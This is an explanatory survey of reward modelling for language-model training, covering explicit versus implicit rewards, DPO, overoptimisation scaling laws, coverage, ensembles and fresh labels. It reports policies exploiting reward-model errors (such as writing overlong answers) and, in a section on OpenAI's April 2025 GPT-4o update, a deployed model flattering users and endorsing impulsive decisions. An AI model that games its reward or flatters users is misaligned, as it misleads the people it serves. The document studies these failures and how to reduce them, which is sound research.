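In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained separately on three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They measured how often each reward ranked a pair of responses in the same order as the label.

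The explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. When a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on Anthropic's data, its implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

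Most of these tests changed the prompts and responses together, but Lin and colleagues also changed them one at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and used responses from Llama 3. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. The second test is closer to fine-tuning, in which the policy's responses keep changing while the prompts stay similar.

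There were exceptions on RewardBench, which groups its comparisons into easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A small Gemma model trained on the Chatbot Arena data scored 60.1% with its implicit reward and 56.3% with an explicit one. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward led by 6 to 7 points. Explicit rewards also lost about 10 points on average when the dataset changed, so a separate reward model reduces the problem of unfamiliar data but doesn't remove it.

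### Particular tokens and hidden states

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the way each reward is computed. An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to the hidden state at the end of the response. Suppose a training step changes only those weights, using one labelled pair. The score of any other response then changes by

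$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model had ranked the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote a dot product. The new response's tokens affect the formula only through its hidden state. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a label on one wording also changes the scores of other wordings.

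The implicit reward uses the original output layer, which has a separate row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose an annotator prefers the answer "yes" to "no", and we test whether training on this preference also gives "certainly" a higher reward than "nope". Let the hidden states be (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.4) for "nope". The explicit score of "certainly" rises by $1.8\,\eta g$ and that of "nope" falls by $1.6\,\eta g$. A training step on the implicit reward changes only the rows for "yes" and "no", so "certainly" and "nope" still have equal rewards.

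Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from its training data stays at exactly 50%, however well it fits that data. In the same setting, an explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

With longer responses, a label can push the implicit reward of a similar response in the wrong direction. Each token in the chosen response affects each token in the new one, with a coefficient of

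$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - \pi(\text{new token}) - \pi(\text{chosen token}) + \langle \pi, \pi' \rangle$$

The first probability is for the new token in the chosen response's context, and the second is for the chosen token in the new response's context. The last term measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "certainly" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other words, so the last term is about 0.25. A chosen "yes" then affects a new "yes" with a coefficient of 0.45 but a new "certainly" with a coefficient of −0.45. Next-token probabilities must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from the words that could have replaced it.

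### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The theory assumes fixed hidden states, but Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments. The first experiment used statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and labelled agreement as better. They then tested both rewards on new wordings such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

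Both rewards ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was right every time and the implicit reward about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards, as expected if the coefficients are negative. The test is extreme, with 80 training prompts, eight different responses and 50 passes through the data.

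In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then tested the models on pairs whose responses GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. They also tested them on mathematics and code, which they treated as a change of domain. The table gives average accuracy over the six models.

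| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| In French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| In Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward was better on all four versions of UltraFeedback, but the implicit reward was as good or better on all three tests in a new domain, averaging 72.0% against 62.1%. So a reward model is not always better at judging unlabelled data.

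Razin and colleagues do not explain the domain results, but the code result may reflect how similar the paired programs are. The explicit reward for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 0.41 standard deviations for code, compared with 1.01 for UltraFeedback. The smaller gap would make sense if the two programs were nearly identical, in which case sensitivity to individual tokens might help to identify the token that matters.

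Training on mathematics gave a different pattern. Both rewards scored about 97% on held-out problems from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%, whereas after training on chat the explicit reward had scored lower than the implicit one on the same kind of test. The implicit reward still scored higher on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%. On the UltraFeedback pairs, neither did better than guessing.

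The 11-point gap on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs is much larger than the gap of under 3 points that Lin and colleagues found for each of their models. Razin and colleagues used far fewer labels and made five passes through them, until both rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. People usually train a reward model for only one pass, so the larger gap may partly result from both models memorising a small dataset.

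#### Other possible causes

An explicit reward normally uses only the final hidden state, while an implicit reward depends on the hidden states at every position. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues built an explicit reward that averaged the hidden states across the whole response, and when they left the reference model out of the implicit reward.

They also tested a simple generative reward model, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the answer to whether the response is correct. This model also handled paraphrases and translations better than the implicit reward did. The implicit reward's difficulty therefore comes from using the probability of the response being judged, not from using token probabilities in general.

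Even implicit rewards can improve with different training. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied implicit rewards for individual steps of a mathematical solution. Ordinary training constrains only the total reward for a whole response, so many ways of dividing the credit among tokens fit the labels equally well. They instead trained the reward to predict, after every token, whether the solution would end correctly. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake, a small Qwen model scored 39.1 with this training and 27.8 with DPO. They used labels for correct answers, not human preferences, but the result suggests that better training could recover part of what implicit rewards lose.

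### Judging a cycle without finding one

Swamy and colleagues explained the advantage of reward models by arguing that good responses are easier to recognise than to write. One extension of this idea is that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the same network also has to learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this extension on a problem where good responses are much easier to recognise than to write.

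A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to its start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The researchers generated graphs with ten points. For each graph, the chosen response was a correct cycle and the rejected response listed the points in an order that didn't form one. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 such pairs, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

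On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The researchers then had the policy behind the implicit reward generate one answer for every training and test graph, and none of the answers was a correct cycle.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model found a correct cycle once in a billion attempts, the new policy could rank every pair correctly and still find one only about once in 7 million attempts.

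So a model can learn to judge responses through an implicit reward without learning to write them, and the need to write can't explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy elsewhere. The test also fits the token explanation, because every response contains the same ten numbers and there are no synonyms to make the implicit reward less accurate.

Swamy and colleagues' main argument still holds. It concerns why a policy trained with a reward model writes better responses than one trained with DPO, and the policy in this test could not write a single correct answer even though it judged pairs almost perfectly. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may still explain why one policy writes better than the other.

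### What better judgement adds to training

Swamy and colleagues had combined the effect of a reward model with that of new responses. The experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) come close to separating the two. The policies were Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on prompts from Anthropic's dataset. A larger reward model, built on Mistral 7B, labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results in place of human raters.

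Iterative DPO repeats Swamy and colleagues' procedure of training the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked of its own responses. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with eight responses per prompt, and ranked the responses with either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of a policy. They also developed an offline method in which an explicit reward model relabels the stored pairs. The table shows each policy's average win rate against the supervised model's responses and the chosen responses in the dataset.

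| Source of the labels | Stored responses | The policy's new responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% (ordinary DPO) | 66.8% |
| Explicit reward model | 68.0% | 72.7% |

The explicit model added 4.7 points on stored responses and 5.9 on new ones. Switching from stored to new responses added 3.5 points without an explicit model and 4.7 with one. The explicit model therefore contributed slightly more, but the split is approximate because the four runs also differ in other details, such as the number of rounds.

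Lin and colleagues found a bigger difference on AlpacaEval 2. Their Gemma policy scored 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds of training on its own responses raised the score to 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled them and 13.9% when an explicit reward model did.

Both results support a separate reward model, though the simulated rater may have given it an advantage. That rater was an explicit reward model whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the explicit reward model trained on those choices had the same form as the rater. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompted language model as the rater. The explicit reward model agreed with its choices 82.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a language model trained as a judge, but they didn't test an implicit reward with this rater.

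#### Soft labels

Ordinary DPO treats every recorded choice as certain. The offline method in Zhang and colleagues' experiments replaces that certainty with a target probability of

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the recorded label keeps. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The update stops increasing the gap between the two responses once the policy's implicit reward gives that probability, and it reverses if the policy becomes more confident.

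This again lowers variance but adds bias, because the estimated probability is less noisy than a single label and includes the explicit model's errors. Two methods that assumed the same uncertainty for every pair did worse than ordinary DPO, with win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%. The benefit therefore came from estimating which comparisons were close.

Soft labels also take less time than generating text. Training with them took 1.55 hours, including fitting the explicit model, compared with 0.92 hours for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. The gains over DPO were smaller with larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, soft labels raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B.

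#### When many labels are wrong

Zhang and colleagues then flipped a random share of the training labels. The table shows the average win rates.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with soft labels | Iterative DPO, explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Real labels would seldom be as bad as those in the last row. Even before any flipping, about 30% of the labels favoured the response the simulated rater scored lower, because the rater chose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Flipping 45% of the labels raises that share to 48%, which leaves almost nothing to learn.

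DPO then produced a policy about as good as the supervised model it started from, winning 52% of their comparisons. Iterative DPO's policy won only 17%, and its average win rate fell with every round. The reward model in iterative DPO had learned almost nothing useful, but the program still trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as if the preference were certain. Soft labels limited the damage because a model with low confidence gives probabilities near 50%, which have little effect on the policy.

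Iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO with 30% of the labels flipped, so moderate noise does not justify dropping the reward model. When labels are noisy, it may be better to keep the reward model's uncertainty than to turn its scores into definite winners and losers.

#### Memorising random labels

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the signal completely by assigning the preferences in the training pairs at random. They then trained an explicit and an implicit reward from the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. After three passes through the data, the explicit reward's training loss was still near the level of guessing. The implicit reward's loss was close to zero, so it had memorised the random labels, and its loss on correctly labelled test pairs had risen.

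One proposed explanation is that explicit and implicit rewards have different output layers. The explicit reward's final layer has about 2,000 weights, while the implicit reward uses about 103 million and adds up a separate term for every token in the response. A more flexible model generally needs more labels before its estimates become reliable.

The test probably overstates the difference in ordinary use. Its learning rate was ten times the one used for DPO in the main experiments, where DPO made only one pass through the data. Explicit reward models can also overfit, as Ouyang and colleagues' first attempts did.

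### Whether accuracy is the right measure

Most of these comparisons count how often a reward ranks two responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, but policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses the current policy is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives three likely responses scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and gives gibberish that the policy never writes a score of −5. It may rank all four correctly, but every response the policy produces gets almost the same reward, so the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so if the variance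 is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of stored responses and the policy's own responses, all labelled by the true reward. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

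| Reward | Accuracy on stored responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on stored responses | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned model worked better than the true reward. But the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could then reverse.

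After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The experiment deliberately included perfectly accurate rewards with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Combining variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The table also shows a problem with measuring accuracy on stored responses. The reward model trained only on stored responses was the most accurate of the three learned models on that kind of response and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that such models worked poorly for training policies. They also trained several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best reward model differed between policies.

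*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the accuracy test harder. Reward models mostly have to pick the one good response out of four, and the prompts are new and written by people. They score about 20 points lower than on the original. The scores predict best-of-n sampling results well, but they predict reinforcement learning results less reliably, since a reward model can do badly there if it comes from a different model family from the policy.

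In the six-model experiment, explicit rewards also separated the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair more widely, by 1.01 standard deviations on average compared with 0.81 for implicit rewards. But this can't explain the explicit model's advantage in iterative DPO, which uses only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses, regardless of how far apart their scores are. That advantage must have come from ranking the policy's own responses more accurately.

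### Testing the cause

Adding paraphrases to the training data would test the token explanation. Researchers could use a language model to reword both responses in every labelled pair, then train both kinds of reward on the original and reworded pairs. If the implicit reward then performed as well as the explicit reward on new wordings, sensitivity to particular tokens would be the main cause of the gap. A developer could then get much of the benefit of a reward model by training the policy on reworded versions of the same labelled pairs. If the explicit reward still performed better, the gap would need another cause, such as the greater flexibility of the implicit reward.

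The test pairs should come from the policy itself at several stages of training. The case for a separate reward model would be much stronger if the explicit reward still matched people's choices between these responses better than the implicit reward did, and if people preferred a policy trained on the explicit reward's rankings. The existing comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result would be more convincing if it also held for much larger ones.

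## Training against a reward model's errors

Even an accurate reward model scores some responses too high, and training makes those responses more likely. Scoring a good response too low does less harm, because the policy can usually give another good one instead. Errors also tend to be largest where people have labelled few responses. Reinforcing these errors is the main drawback of scoring everything the policy writes, and the problem grows as training continues.

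### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, which probably has both above-average quality and above-average error. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

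The last column of the table changes one assumption. One response in 1,000 is now of an unusual kind with a true quality of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 8.

| Responses generated | Average winning score | Average true quality | True quality with a rare, overrated kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
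| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

With random errors alone, choosing from more responses keeps improving true quality, although the winning score overstates it by a growing amount. When the rare kind of response is included, true quality peaks between 50 and 100 responses and then falls. A set of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the rare kind, which then wins. The average winning score still rises, to 6.7, so a trainer who watched only the scores would see steady improvement.

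If people compared 5,000 random pairs of these responses, only about ten pairs would include the rare kind. The reward model could therefore be very accurate on held-out comparisons and still have this fault.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* had found that summaries got worse when a policy was optimised too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first detailed measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to score the results.

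They measured how far each policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

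Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. Setting the slope to zero puts the peaks at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

All the improvement is gone at twice the peak distance with best-of-n sampling, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning.

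Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has less support. It can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

The third column of the table shows that random error can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than people want.

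#### Reward-model size, data and policy size

The smaller reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger ones allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and quality reached a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ shrank as the reward model grew.

More labels also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than guessing. A model trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones lowered it to 0.655.

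Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger one didn't exploit the reward model faster. It also started out better and gained less. A comparison of only two sizes can't establish a trend.

#### How good a stand-in the gold model is

One of the paper's examples is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the small reward model scored highest was a sponge, the correct answer, which the gold model scored 0.48. The top answer among 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. The top answer among 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge.

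The gold model is therefore an imperfect judge of quality. It also has the same architecture as the models trained on its labels, so it may share some of their errors. In that case, the experiment would not detect those errors and would understate over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also point out that people's labels may not reflect what they want, a source of over-optimisation that their set-up leaves out.

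### How many labels a given amount of training needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, trained on $M$ comparisons, can improve the average reward by no more than

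$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. The $K$ in this bound produces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had measured. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

The formula suggests that the KL divergence can grow with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so doubling them allows only slightly more optimisation. If $p$ is 0.01, 50,000 comparisons allow a divergence of about 6.9, and 100,000 allow about 7.6.

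To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each reward model. For the smallest model and error-free labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation, the logarithm itself 99.0%, and a straight line 57.1%. So the improvement from more labels is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain.

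The proof does not account for generalisation, because in it a label on one response gives no information about any other. In the experiment, however, the reward models chose among unlabelled responses to new prompts. The formula may therefore fit for reasons other than those in the proof. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and trained no policies, so the suggested limits on KL divergence remain untested in ordinary RLHF.

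### DPO over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also affects policies trained with DPO, even though DPO doesn't use a reward model's scores. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three offline methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven KL coefficients for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

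For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the KL coefficient was low enough for the policy to move far, the best policy often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

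The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. A length penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline, so the policies must also have exploited other features.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because neither DPO's loss nor the accuracy of its implicit reward predicted which policy would write the best summaries. Trainers need a separate measure of quality, such as new human comparisons or a judge.

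The cause differs from that in RLHF. DPO doesn't score unlabelled responses, and its loss leaves their probabilities largely undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small neural network that chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on a single preference between two sequences. The probabilities of both sequences fell, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences that weren't in the data.

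Omitting the reward model therefore removes one source of error but doesn't prevent over-optimisation. These experiments didn't include RLHF, so they can't show which method over-optimises more. Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence, which suggests that over-optimisation is often worse in offline training.

### Coverage and pessimism

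*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a reward model can fit its labels as well as possible and still produce a bad policy. In the paper's example with four possible responses, a policy that always gives the response the reward model scores highest falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are.

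Suppose people compare response A with B 1,000 times, and their choices put A's score 1 point above B's. They compare C with B only once. C is much worse than B, but people still choose it over B 20% of the time. If the one label happens to favour C, its fitted score rises as far as the trainer allows, say to 3 points above B's, and the policy always answers C. Another 1,000 labels on A and B would not correct this.

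Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means judging each response by its estimated reward minus a penalty that is larger when the data cover the response poorly. In the example, the penalty could be 4 divided by the square root of the response's number of labels. A then scores 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 and C scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the policy answers A. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels.

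The calculation needs a measure of how well the data cover each response. Zhu and colleagues can compute this measure because they assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a neural network, trainers have to approximate it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is one such approximation, since it keeps the policy near responses that earlier models often produced.

KL divergence from the starting policy only loosely approximates how far a policy has moved from the labeled responses. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 5%, the KL divergence is only about 0.5 nats, even though that response is now 50,000 times as likely and probably has no labels.

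#### What offline training needs from the data

*The Importance of Online Data* compares how much coverage RLHF and DPO need. It measures coverage by the largest importance weight, assuming that the reference model generated the labelled responses. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on this weight for every policy that training might produce. RLHF's guarantee requires the limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the KL penalty rules out the others.

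The proof for DPO uses three responses, and the reference model generates only two of them, each half the time. If people like those two equally and the KL coefficient is 0.1, a policy can have implicit rewards that are only 0.1 too low for both, yet give each a probability of about 18%. The remaining probability, about 63%, goes to the third response, which nobody has compared with anything.

RLHF avoids this only if the reward model's scores are bounded, since an unbounded score for the third response would have the same effect. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the policy's KL divergence is at most 2 divided by the KL coefficient, or 20 in this example. That is twice the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling. RLHF's guarantee is therefore better than DPO's, but at common settings it still allows far more divergence than Gao and colleagues found safe.

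#### How new responses improve coverage

Coverage can improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO that collects labels on the current policy's responses after each round. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one. Its responses then cover the best policy's responses better, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

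Write $C$ for how poorly the initial policy covers the best one, $\varepsilon$ for the acceptable error, and $R$ for a limit on how far apart the two policies can be. Ignoring constants and minor factors, the numbers of labels needed are

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{with new responses: } \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $R = 5$, offline training needs about 100,000 labels and training on new responses needs about 3,900. Poor coverage still means the first batch needs many labels, but it no longer multiplies the number needed to reach high precision.

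The theory assumes that labels reflect people's true preferences, but in the experiments a public reward model supplied the labels. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes of offline DPO raised the win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds with new responses raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%.

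Each round also gave the policy another chance to exploit the labeller's errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if the labeller's preferences differ from people's, the policy will converge to the labeller's. New responses improve coverage if their labels are reliable, but scoring them with an old reward model can make results worse, as Zhang and colleagues found when nearly half the original labels were wrong.

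### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

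Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. In a hypothetical example, the candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1.0. If user ratings count half as much as the main signal, the candid answer has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.9. If both count equally, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2.

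OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model in a limited comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

More labels of the same kind would not have prevented this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels were correct by definition, and the reward model misjudged responses the labels didn't cover. In OpenAI's case, the labels favored something the company didn't want, and the limited comparison with users probably had the same bias. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the user-rating signal and kept the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

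### How well the remedies work

#### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. When they added one, the policy stopped changing sooner, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was no better, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A penalty on newly generated responses helped DPO more. *The Importance of Online Data* tests HyPO, which trains on the stored pairs with DPO's loss and also has the policy write new responses. HyPO uses these responses, without labels or scores, only to measure and limit the policy's KL divergence. The table gives results for Reddit summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

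| Policy | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO gives a developer some of the benefit of online training without a reward model, but it did worse than published results for PPO on the same task.

The penalty also has to measure drift from a fixed starting point. REBEL, a method that Kim and colleagues tested, measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model. If every round reaches its exact solution, five rounds have the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by five. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the earlier rounds' changes kept improving and reached 44.1%. The gap is small, but Kim and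 colleagues had predicted the decline from their theory.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same labels. The models should agree where labels are plentiful. When they disagree, a trainer can apply a practical form of pessimism by using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for the disagreement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested cautious scoring in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. With best-of-n sampling, cautious scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved results by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, it reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

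An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles left some faults in place because all their members made similar mistakes.

Suppose that, in the selection example, half of the variance in each model's error is common to all the models and the rest is independent. Averaging the scores of five models raises the true quality of the top-rated of 100 responses from 1.77 to 1.98. An unlimited number of models would raise it only to 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reward model. The rare, overrated kind of response would still be chosen if every model overrated it.

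#### Fresh labels

New labels on the current policy's responses can correct shared errors, provided the labellers notice them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a trainer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and fits a new reward model before each one. Their formula then becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

so at a given distance, each doubling of the number of stages adds $0.69\,\beta d$ to the gold score.

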